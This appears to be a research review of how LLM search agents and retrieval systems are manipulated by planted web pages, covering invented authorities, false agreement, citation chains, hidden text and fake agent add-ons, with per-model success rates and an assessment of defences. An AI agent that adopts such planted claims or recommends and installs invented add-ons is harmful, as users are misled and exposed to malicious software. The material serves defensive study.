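| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

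The first column understates how dangerous the trust manipulations are, because its averages include three other attacks that rarely worked, two with hidden text and one with a misleading search summary.

Resistance varies even among models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the target, while Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended it in 12.5% of cases. Models are also vulnerable on different subjects. In finance cases, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target 24% of the time and Qwen3.6 Plus never did, but their rates were closer on consumer technology (38% and 32%).

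*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* also reports that the most effective attack depends on the model. False agreement beat the citation chain by 32 cases to 29 on Gemini 3 Flash and by 23 to 22 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but chance could easily produce differences this small. The difference is much clearer for Kimi K2.6, which accepted the citation chain in 13 cases and false agreement in one.

Claude Sonnet's failure rate of zero also has a margin of error. If the 264 attacks were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 1.1% would resist all of them about one time in twenty. Claude's answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's goal in eight cases (3.0%), but ineffective attacks produced such shifts at a similar rate through ordinary variation.

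### Different routes to resistance

The three models the researchers single out as robust behaved differently from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated. GPT-5.4-mini ran a second search in only 19% of cases, so the researchers suggest it relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, averaging 4.9 searches per query, compared with 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.4 for GPT-5.4-mini.

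The number of searches doesn't explain resistance by itself. MiniMax M2.7 searched about as little as GPT-5.4-mini but recommended the target far more often. Across all thirteen models, the rank correlation between average searches and attack success is about 0.3, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

What a model searches for may matter more, because only searches on other subjects reached the live web, which contained no planted pages. DeepSeek V4 Pro made about 483 live-web searches, while the more vulnerable V4 Flash made about 34. But finding honest pages helps only if the model gives them enough weight. Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 175 live-web searches, more than any model except V4 Pro, and was still among the most vulnerable.

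### Resistance that fails on another task

GPT-5.4-mini lost nearly all its resistance when the recommendation was a software add-on. The researchers planted three agreeing pages about invented add-ons for three agent systems (OpenClaw, Anthropic Skills and Hermes Agent). The six tasks for each system included payroll, travel and trading. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the 18 invented add-ons, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

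In a separate set of 26 OpenClaw cases, the type of attack hardly mattered. Across five attack types, GPT-5.4-mini accepted every invented add-on and GPT-5.5 accepted all but one. Text hidden in a page's code succeeded on GPT-5.4-mini in all four add-on cases, although it had never succeeded on that model in the main experiment. The risk to the user was also higher, because a model that accepts an add-on may give the user a command that installs it.

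Reliance on prior knowledge could explain both results, though the study didn't test this. A model can name an established password manager from memory, but it may not know of any add-on for running payroll in OpenClaw. Claude's zero means less for OpenClaw, where Claude gave no useful answer even without planted pages, than for Hermes Agent, where it rejected nothing legitimate.

Another experiment almost reverses the ranking of GPT and Gemini models. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 418 factual questions and a web search tool. They replaced the correct answer in the search results with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted the wrong answer least often, in 41% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini adopted it in 72% of cases, and in 66% of cases where it had answered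 the question correctly without searching.

These figures come from honest pages that the researchers altered, so they don't measure an ordinary planting attack. But they show that GPT-5.4-mini doesn't simply favor what it learned in training over retrieved text. When the false answer was a made-up name or an implausible number, the rate at which it adopted that answer fell to 22%, compared with 29% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Unfamiliar names may therefore have helped it resist the invented brands in SearchGEO, though they didn't protect it from invented add-ons.

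Bi and colleagues found much less resistance among leading models than SearchGEO did. They gave ten agents 120 shopping queries and a collection of about 72,000 real web pages, to which they added 770 planted pages promoting invented brands. They presented the same false claims in three ways: as plain assertions, inside ordinary guides and reviews, or with apparent support such as ratings and certifications. This table shows how often each agent recommended an invented brand after seeing a planted page about it, including weak recommendations such as "worth considering":

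| Model | Plain assertion | Guide or review | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |
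| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53.1% | 67.7% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% |

Judging from the percentages, each figure appears to be based on about 60 cases, so the margin of error is around 12 points and small differences could be due to chance. Apparent support clearly helped the attacker against Claude Opus 4.8 but made no clear difference against Kimi K3.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are different models, so the contrast between 51.6% here and zero in SearchGEO doesn't show that one model changed its behaviour. Both experiments included DeepSeek V4 Flash, which allows a more direct comparison. It was the fourth most vulnerable of the thirteen models in SearchGEO, yet here its average rate was the third lowest of the ten. A model's rank in one experiment may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank in another.

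### Similar scores and different failures

Models behaved much more uniformly in the study of repetition, where all thirteen open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) came to favour the repeated table. However, the study forced a choice between two answers, which can hide differences between models.

Schuster and colleagues ran a test without repetition in which the same models could reply that a question had no answer. With both sources named, OLMo-2-7B gave this reply an average probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5-14B gave it 55.9%. Models within a family can also differ, as Qwen2.5-7B gave it only 2.8%.

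Lee and Kim found a similar problem with the attack success rate. These are their results for all five models, with six varied planted passages forced into each list:

| Model | Right | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.9% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 21.1% |
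| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.6% | 17.4% | 48.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 16.1% | 48.3% | 23.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B gave the attacker's answer almost equally often. When they failed in other ways, Qwen usually abstained, while GPT-OSS-120B usually gave a different wrong answer. Part of this difference comes from the test, because GPT-OSS-120B ran out of space before finishing 14% to 23% of its answers, and the scoring program counted those as wrong.

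Models also respond differently to sources that merely look disreputable. When Rousseau and colleagues included such sources in simulated searches, GPT-5-mini abstained more often at low reasoning effort. At high effort it kept searching, and it reached its limit of 100 searches in 63% of runs, compared with 32% when the sources looked respectable. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, failed more often to finish its answer in the required format, with the failure rate rising from 11% to 35%.

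Rousseau and colleagues attribute the indifference of several other open agents to narrow training that rewards correct final answers. But those agents were also small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the effects of training and size are hard to separate.

### Size

Larger models tend to resist planted documents better than smaller ones from the same family, but the advantage is often modest and has exceptions. In SearchGEO, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, failed half as often as V4 Flash, with 284 billion. DeepSeek announced both models in the same month, so release date doesn't explain the difference.

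Yang and colleagues' search test included five pairs of larger and smaller models from the same generation. The larger model adopted the false answer less often in every pair, by 4 to 13 percentage points. This is small compared with the 42-point range across all fourteen models. But when the researchers altered a calculation program's results, GPT-OSS-120B adopted the wrong result slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B.

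Reasoning before answering made more difference than size in that test. The reasoning version of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters adopted the false answer in 63% of cases, compared with 82% for the version without reasoning and 76% for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and no reasoning. Reasoning also helped when Bi and colleagues switched it on and off within the same model. It lowered the rate at which Kimi K3 recommended invented brands from 48% to 38%, and the rate for Qwen3.8-27B from 50% to 34%.

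Larger retrievers can also keep more planted passages from reaching the answering model. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) measured how often planted passages reached the top 20 results of retrievers built on Qwen3. On one question collection, the rate fell from 25.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% with 8 billion. On another, the 4-billion-parameter retriever did slightly better than the largest one. The study compared sizes within a single family, so its results don't show that a large retriever from one company would beat a small one from another.

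Larger models are not always more robust. The smallest of Lee and Kim's five models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the attacker's answer least often in the main test, partly because it abstained so often. But on a separate set of trivia questions, it gave the attacker's answer in 28% of cases, compared with 18% for Llama-3.1-70B. Larger models generally scored higher in *Retrieval-Aware Robustness Evaluation* (2025), which tests how well systems cope with altered questions and documents, but Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-14B, and GPT-4.1-mini scored below the smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

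### Release date and price

Newer models aren't reliably more resistant. Amirshahi and colleagues found GPT-5 about as vulnerable to false health documents as GPT-4.1. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a lower overall rate than the older Gemini 3 Flash but accepted the citation chain more often. Yang and colleagues also ran a subset of their search test questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and each model adopted the plausible false answer about half the time.

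The three Qwen models that Bi and colleagues tested differ in both release date and size, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Qwen3.8-27B was much more resistant than Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an older model with nearly fifteen times as many parameters. However, the larger model uses only 17 billion parameters per token, so the total exaggerates the difference in computation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is newer than the large model and was about as vulnerable, but it uses only 3 billion parameters per token.

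In SearchGEO, the cheaper tier failed more often in each of the four families with more than one model. The researchers warn that "pricing tiers effectively become safety tiers" when users can't see this difference. The pattern doesn't hold across companies, since GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, resisted far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A more expensive model also doesn't always avoid the mistakes of a cheaper one. Both of GPT-5.4-mini's failures were among GPT-5.4-nano's 17, as expected if nano were just a weaker version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 23 cases that Gemini 3.5 Flash handled correctly, while Flash failed in 35 that Pro handled correctly. That difference could be due to chance, so Pro's advantage over Flash is uncertain. For the DeepSeek models, the corresponding split was 5 to 34, which is much stronger evidence that the larger model resists better.

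### The newest models

Researchers don't yet appear to have published any tests of planted documents on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, including tests of how such documents change these models' ratings of sources. Developers may have run unpublished tests. The closest published results come from the experiments described earlier, in which the prompt told GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 how the reports depended on one another.

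Results for a model may also not hold for the product built on it. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 security studies and found none that tested poisoning end to end on a commercial product. Liu and colleagues' live tests came close but didn't measure endorsement. In both SearchGEO and Bi and colleagues' experiment, the researchers controlled what the search tool returned. A commercial assistant may rank and filter pages differently before its model reads them, so its users could face a higher or lower risk than these results suggest.

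## Defences and their limits

An operator can't control what other people publish, but can change which documents reach the model, what instructions accompany them, and how the model was trained. Each defence addresses a particular mechanism:

| Defence | Mechanism it addresses |
|---|---|
| Duplicate filter | Copies that fill the fetched list and repeat a claim |
| Defence prompt | Ready acceptance of invented authorities and false agreement |
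| Training against repetition | The extra influence of repeated text |
| Weights by source type | Planted documents from kinds of source that are often unreliable |
| Credibility filter or reliability-guided reasoning | Claims that a model can recognise as doubtful |
| Separate rating | Decoys, and anchoring on earlier ratings |
| Provenance records | Several documents with a common origin |

### Removing duplicates

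The simplest duplicate filter compares words. The Jaccard similarity of two passages, also called their token overlap, is

J = number of different words in both passages / number of different words in either

Suppose one planted page contains the sentence "GlucoBalance Pro lowers blood sugar" and another contains "GlucoBalance Pro reduces blood sugar". The two sentences have six distinct words between them and share four, so their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.67. A third page contains "Patients taking GlucoBalance Pro had less glucose". This sentence and the first have ten distinct words between them and share only two, so J is 0.20. A filter with a threshold of 0.60 would flag the second sentence as a near-duplicate of the first but miss the third, which makes much the same claim.

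Lee and Kim tested such a filter on the planted passages for their 500 questions. They also tested an embedding filter, which turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. To estimate false alarms, they ran the embedding filter on pairs of honest passages about the same topic:

| Filter | Threshold | Identical copies caught | Varied passages caught | Honest pairs flagged |
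|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding | 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Embedding | 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding | 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |

The varied passages had an average overlap of only 0.27, so a threshold of 0.60 was far too high to catch them. A lower threshold would catch some, but it could also flag legitimate passages, because passages on the same topic share words. Lee and Kim give no false-alarm rate for this filter.

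The embedding filter's false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the last column. Detection is measured per group of six planted passages, while false alarms are measured per pair. A list of ten documents contains 45 pairs, so if all ten were honest and as similar as the tested pairs, the filter would wrongly flag about five pairs at a threshold of 0.90 and about one at 0.95.

Lee and Kim also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The filter flags unusually predictable text, and it caught 99.0% of the varied groups. They give no false-alarm rate for it either, and well-edited honest prose can also be predictable.

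These tests measured detection, not whether answers improved after the filter removed the flagged passages. Even a perfect duplicate filter would probably keep one copy of the planted claim. In the health experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, a single false document beside one helpful document cut GPT-4.1's correct answers by more than half.

The filter also has to choose which copy to keep. Schuster and colleagues argue that a realistic system shouldn't remove duplicates without considering their sources. If a civil registry and a social media user publish the same table, a filter that keeps only the user's copy removes the claim's best support.

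The embedding filter in Bara's test responded mainly to wording and hardly at all to whether reports shared a source. When Bara reworded reports from one memo without changing their revenue figures, the filter counted them as separate evidence, so the share of 95% intervals that contained the true revenue fell by 12.5 percentage points.

### Instructions to weigh sources

A defence prompt is the easiest protection for an operator to add, because it requires no new software or training. Schuster and colleagues told their models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess those sources' credibility, and not let mere repetition influence the choice. This moved the models back towards their original preference for government sources, but in most cases did not restore it.

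The prompt warning models about repetition reduced the effect of a table repeated under one username more than that of the same table under two usernames. An attacker who uses a different name for each copy would therefore lose less influence. Schuster and colleagues also tried a milder prompt that asked models only to consider the sources, because ordinary users are unlikely to warn a model about repetition.

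The SearchGEO experiment in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* tested a longer prompt on three of its more vulnerable models. The researchers based the prompt on guidance from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security advice for software developers. It ranked evidence in five tiers and told the agent to check that web domains were authentic, require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat all web content as potentially hostile.

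The researchers also ran the same models inside OpenClaw, the open-source assistant described earlier, using its default instructions and tools. This table shows how often each model recommended the attacker's product:

| Model | Manipulation | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | All six attacks | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| | Invented authority | 27.3% | 25.0% | 59.1% |
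| | False agreement | 72.7% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| | Citation chain | 65.9% | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | All six attacks | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| | Invented authority | 22.7% | 18.2% | 11.4% |
| | False agreement | 34.1% | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| | Citation chain | 61.4% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | All six attacks | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| | Invented authority | 25.0% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
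| | False agreement | 29.5% | 6.8% | 18.2% |
| | Citation chain | 45.5% | 25.0% | 43.2% |

The prompt cut MiniMax M2.7's overall rate by about two thirds but Gemini 3 Flash's by only about a fifth. Much of Gemini's improvement was on made-up evidence hidden in a page's code, where its rate fell from 18.2% to zero. Its results for the invented authority and the citation chain each changed by one case in 44, which could easily be chance.

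Three planted pages that look unconnected appear to satisfy the defence prompt's requirement for two or three independent sources. But the prompt still reduced the success rate of false agreement by 18 to 23 percentage points on all three models, perhaps because it made them more suspicious in general. Such suspicion can harm honest sources, as Claude's false rejections of OpenClaw showed. The experiment didn't measure how often the prompt led models to reject genuine products.

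### The surrounding agent software

OpenClaw's effect depended on the model. On Gemini 3 Flash, the invented-authority attack succeeded in 26 of 44 cases inside OpenClaw, compared with 12 outside it. On the other two models, OpenClaw reduced the attack's success. The researchers didn't identify which part of OpenClaw caused the difference, so an operator can't assume that software which protects one model will protect another.

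The researchers also had to change the set-up to make the comparison fair. OpenClaw normally keeps one continuous session, which would have let earlier cases influence later ones, so they started a new session for each case. OpenClaw's default instructions made DeepSeek V4 Flash give no reply to 60% of the queries, so they added a message telling it to answer.

The third change was an instruction to search the web. Without it, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 29% of cases and MiniMax M2.7 in 0.3%. A model that doesn't search can't read a planted page, so an unmodified OpenClaw might have seemed much safer. But its users would have received answers without current information.

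### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues tried to train a model so that repeating a table would no longer change its answer. They started with two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They kept one copy fixed as the teacher and trained only a small set of parameters added to the other, the student.

Each training example had two versions. One showed two conflicting tables once each, and the other repeated one of them. The student learned to give the answer probabilities that the teacher gave without repetition, whichever version it received. Training minimised this loss, a measure of the student's error:

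L = 0.2 × D(T ‖ S₁) + 0.8 × D(T ‖ S₂)

T is the teacher's set of answer probabilities without repetition. S₁ and S₂ are the student's probabilities without and with repetition. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term preserves the model's original preferences, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

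Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 70%. The student also gives it 70% without repetition, but only 40% when the social media table appears twice. The first term is then zero. The second divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.6) = 0.18

so the loss is 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.15. Training adjusts the student until its answer with repetition moves back towards 70%. A final 200 training steps used only the first term, to recover more of the original preferences.

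The researchers trained on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and private persons. They then tested the student on other fictional entities, with government and social media sources that it hadn't seen in training. The test prompt also asked the model to consider source credibility, so these results combine the effects of training and prompting. They are averages over seven training runs, in percentage points:

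| Conflict | Shift caused by repetition | Preference for government without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% when a government table conflicted with an unattributed one, and by 78.3% when it conflicted with one from social media. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government over the unattributed table, and its preference for government over social media grew. Subtracting the remaining effect of repetition from each preference suggests, roughly, that the government table now wins by about 12 points against a repeated unattributed table but by only about 2 points against a repeated social media table.

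This method requires access to a model's parameters, so someone who uses a commercial model through its provider usually can't apply it. The test used one small model, exact copies and a choice between two letters. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method works for more realistic conflicts and tasks. It may not help against rewordings, which often worked better than exact copies in other studies.

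Training also reduced the difference between how the model responded to two accounts named above one table and how it responded to two accounts with a table each. That helps if one person runs both accounts. But if two people checked a fact separately and reported it in the same format, the trained model might give their agreement too little weight. The student also learns the teacher's trust in anything with an official-sounding name, because it imitates the teacher.

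### Fixed weights by source type

An operator can decide in advance how much to trust each kind of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the query by a weight for its type:

score = similarity × weight

| Source type | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
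| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The system fetches the 15 documents most similar to the query, then keeps the five with the highest weighted scores. The researchers chose the weights by judgment instead of estimating them from data.

They tested the method with ten medical queries on a collection of 120 documents. Ten of the documents contained false or misleading claims and were labelled "user-generated" or "AI-generated". The share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14. Misleading documents took fewer places on four queries, more on two, and the same number on the other four.

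That result is weak for a test in which every misleading document carried a low-weight label, which an attacker would try to avoid. Suppose a planted page has a similarity of 0.90 to the query, and a genuine government page has 0.85. With an accurate "AI-generated" label, the planted page scores 0.27 and the government page 0.77. If the attacker makes the planted page look peer-reviewed and the system labels it that way, it scores 0.86 and outranks the government page. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that a forged label would bypass the penalty entirely. The weights would then help the attacker by widening the planted page's lead.

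The weights also penalise legitimate new sources. If the system can't classify a new clinic's website, even a page that matches the query perfectly scores only 0.35. A peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.37 would rank above it, as would an equally relevant forum post.

A narrower range of weights would penalise new sources less but would also improve the results less. On four of the queries, reducing the gap between the highest and lowest weights from 0.65 to 0.25 lowered the share of relevant documents in the top five from 80% to 55%, close to the 50% found without weights.

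The researchers also tried updating the weights after each query, using simulated feedback based on the correct labels. The weight for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995, while the weight for unknown sources stayed at 0.35 because none reached the top five. A new source whose low weight keeps it out of the top five therefore has no way to gain a higher weight.

### Credibility filters and reliability-guided reasoning

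A system can score what a document claims instead of relying on its label. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to use such scores. The simplest is to show them to the model in the prompt. A credibility filter also removes documents below a fixed threshold. Another method, CrAM, keeps every document but reduces the model's attention to low-scoring ones.

Their own method, ReliableRAG, scores individual claims, since a document can contain both true and false ones:

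1. A language model turns each document into short claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
2. Another model call checks whether the subject and object are real and established, and whether the relation between them is true. It then gives the claim a credibility score from 0 to 10.
3. The system combines each claim's credibility with its relevance to the question and selects the most reliable claims.
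4. A model adds one of these claims to a chain of evidence or decides that the chain is complete. The system develops several chains in parallel and keeps the most probable ones.
5. The model answers from the finished chains.

The reliability score in the third step is

R = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

where α sets the balance between the two. Jiang and colleagues got the best balance with α at 0.4. Suppose, with credibility rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that a false claim has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.3, while a true claim has 0.7 and 0.9. The false claim scores 0.54 and the true one 0.82. If the scoring model wrongly gives the false claim a credibility of 0.9 as well, it scores 0.90 and comes first.

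How much these methods help therefore depends on who assigns the scores. Jiang and colleagues tested them with ideal scores, which correctly mark the false material, and with scores from a language model. In this test, Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions that each required facts from several documents, and one document per question contained misinformation:

| Method | Correct answers, ideal scores | Correct answers, model's scores |
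|---|---|---|
| Scores shown in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Credibility filter | – | 38.6% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG | 53.4% | 40.3% |

Without a defence, the model answered 19.3% of questions correctly, down from 49.9% when there was no misinformation. Every method recovered much of this loss using the model's own scores, but all did worse than with ideal scores. ReliableRAG beat the simple filter by only 1.7 points, though it led by 6.5 and 4.2 points on two other question collections. The table shows the version of ReliableRAG that did better with the model's scores. Another version, which led with ideal scores, fell to 32.3% with the model's scores, below the filter.

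ReliableRAG also needs many more model calls, because it has to extract and score every claim before it can build the chains. An operator with a fixed collection can extract and score the claims in advance, but a search agent that fetches new pages would have to do so while the user waits.

A forged label can't raise a document's score directly, because the second step assesses the claim itself. Its check for established entities might flag an invented supplement such as GlucoBalance Pro. But a model that relies on its training may just as readily flag a genuine product that went on sale last week. The test used questions about facts from Wikipedia, so it doesn't show how the method treats genuine new products.

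### Rating each document separately

If a system rates each document in a separate model call with no session history, neither a decoy nor earlier ratings can affect that document's score. Removing session memory alone weakened the decoy effect in Liu and He's experiment, but the target and the decoy were still in the same prompt.

In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) measured what separate rating does for answers. A model gave each document a score, and the system passed the five best to the same model to answer from. In one test, Mistral-7B answered 500 trivia questions, with up to five genuine passages and five distracting ones for each. The distractors were either generated passages that supported a plausible wrong answer or real passages about other questions:

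| Method | Calls to rate ten documents | Correct with false passages | Correct with unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0 | 41.6% | 71.4% |
| One relevance rating each | 10 | 47.8% | 78.2% |
| One quality rating each | 10 | 51.4% | 77.2% |
| Three quality ratings each | 30 | 51.0% | 76.8% |

One round of ratings improved the answers, but extra rounds did not reliably improve them further. With false passages, the model still answered about half of the questions correctly. A false passage that directly answers the question is highly relevant, so a relevance rating can't be expected to remove it. The quality rating worked somewhat better.

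The gain came mainly from changing which documents reached the model, so separate rating helps most when the system discards many of the documents it fetches. On three other collections, small ranking models that need much less compute improved answers about as much as the language model's ratings did.

Lee and colleagues also tried a method that compared each document with evidence from the others and raised the scores of claims with majority support. This method took about twice as many calls as a single rating and was not reliably more accurate. An attacker could also raise a document's score by planting others that agree with it, although the study didn't test this.

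Documents that are rated separately can still affect one another once they share a context. If three planted pages each get a good score, the model reads all three together, and their apparent agreement can sway its answer. The system could instead answer from each source separately and take a vote, as RA-RAG does, but each planted source would then get a vote.

Separate rating also prevents useful comparisons, such as lowering an article's score because another one reports that its main study was retracted.

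None of the studies cited here tested separate credibility ratings against a decoy. Such a test could confirm that the decoy doesn't change the scores, but it is more important to test whether the decoy still affects the answer when both it and the target pass the filter.

### Recording provenance

A provenance record identifies the source of a document's information, such as the study behind a news article. Bara's theorem shows that a system can't always identify that source from the text alone. With accurate records, a system can count several reports on one study as a single line of evidence, however different their wording.

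In Bara's revenue experiment, a formula that used the reports' known origin avoided most of the overconfidence. But Bara had created the memos and knew which memo each report came from. A search agent would first have to find out each report's origin, and none of the studies cited here tested provenance records on an agent that reads planted web pages.

A citation chain seems the easiest manipulation to catch by discounting duplicate sources, because a system that followed the citations would find a single origin. False agreement is harder to catch because the pages cite nothing in common. An invented authority on a single page has no duplicates to discount, so the system would still have to judge whether the institution is real.

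*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* argues for tracking provenance and checking source independence and citation chains. The researchers expect these defences to work better than prompts because they examine the evidence that an attacker manipulates, but the experiment tested none of them. The researchers also point out that defence takes more work than attack, since an attacker publishes a few pages once while the defender has to check sources for every query.

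Even accurate records of where sources come from don't show every way the sources depend on each other. Two datasets can sample the same population, two sensors can pick up the same interference, and two articles can rely on a source that neither mentions. Records also don't show how strongly a common origin correlates two reports, so the system still needs an estimate of that correlation to determine how much to discount them.

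Records can also be false. If a system gives independent sources more weight, an attacker gains by hiding a common origin or inventing separate ones. Bara calls the question of how to reward truthful records an open problem. Honest publishers may also have good reasons to keep their sources secret. A journalist might want to show that two reports came from different people without naming either of them. Bara suggests that cryptography might let publishers prove that their sources don't overlap without identifying those sources, but doesn't test such a system.

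When a system doesn't know how documents are related, it can combine them with a method designed to avoid overconfidence however correlated they are. In the extreme case, it would count six pages without records as little more than one. That would greatly reduce the effect of false agreement, but six small publishers who had each checked a fact independently would also count as little more than one if they couldn't prove it.
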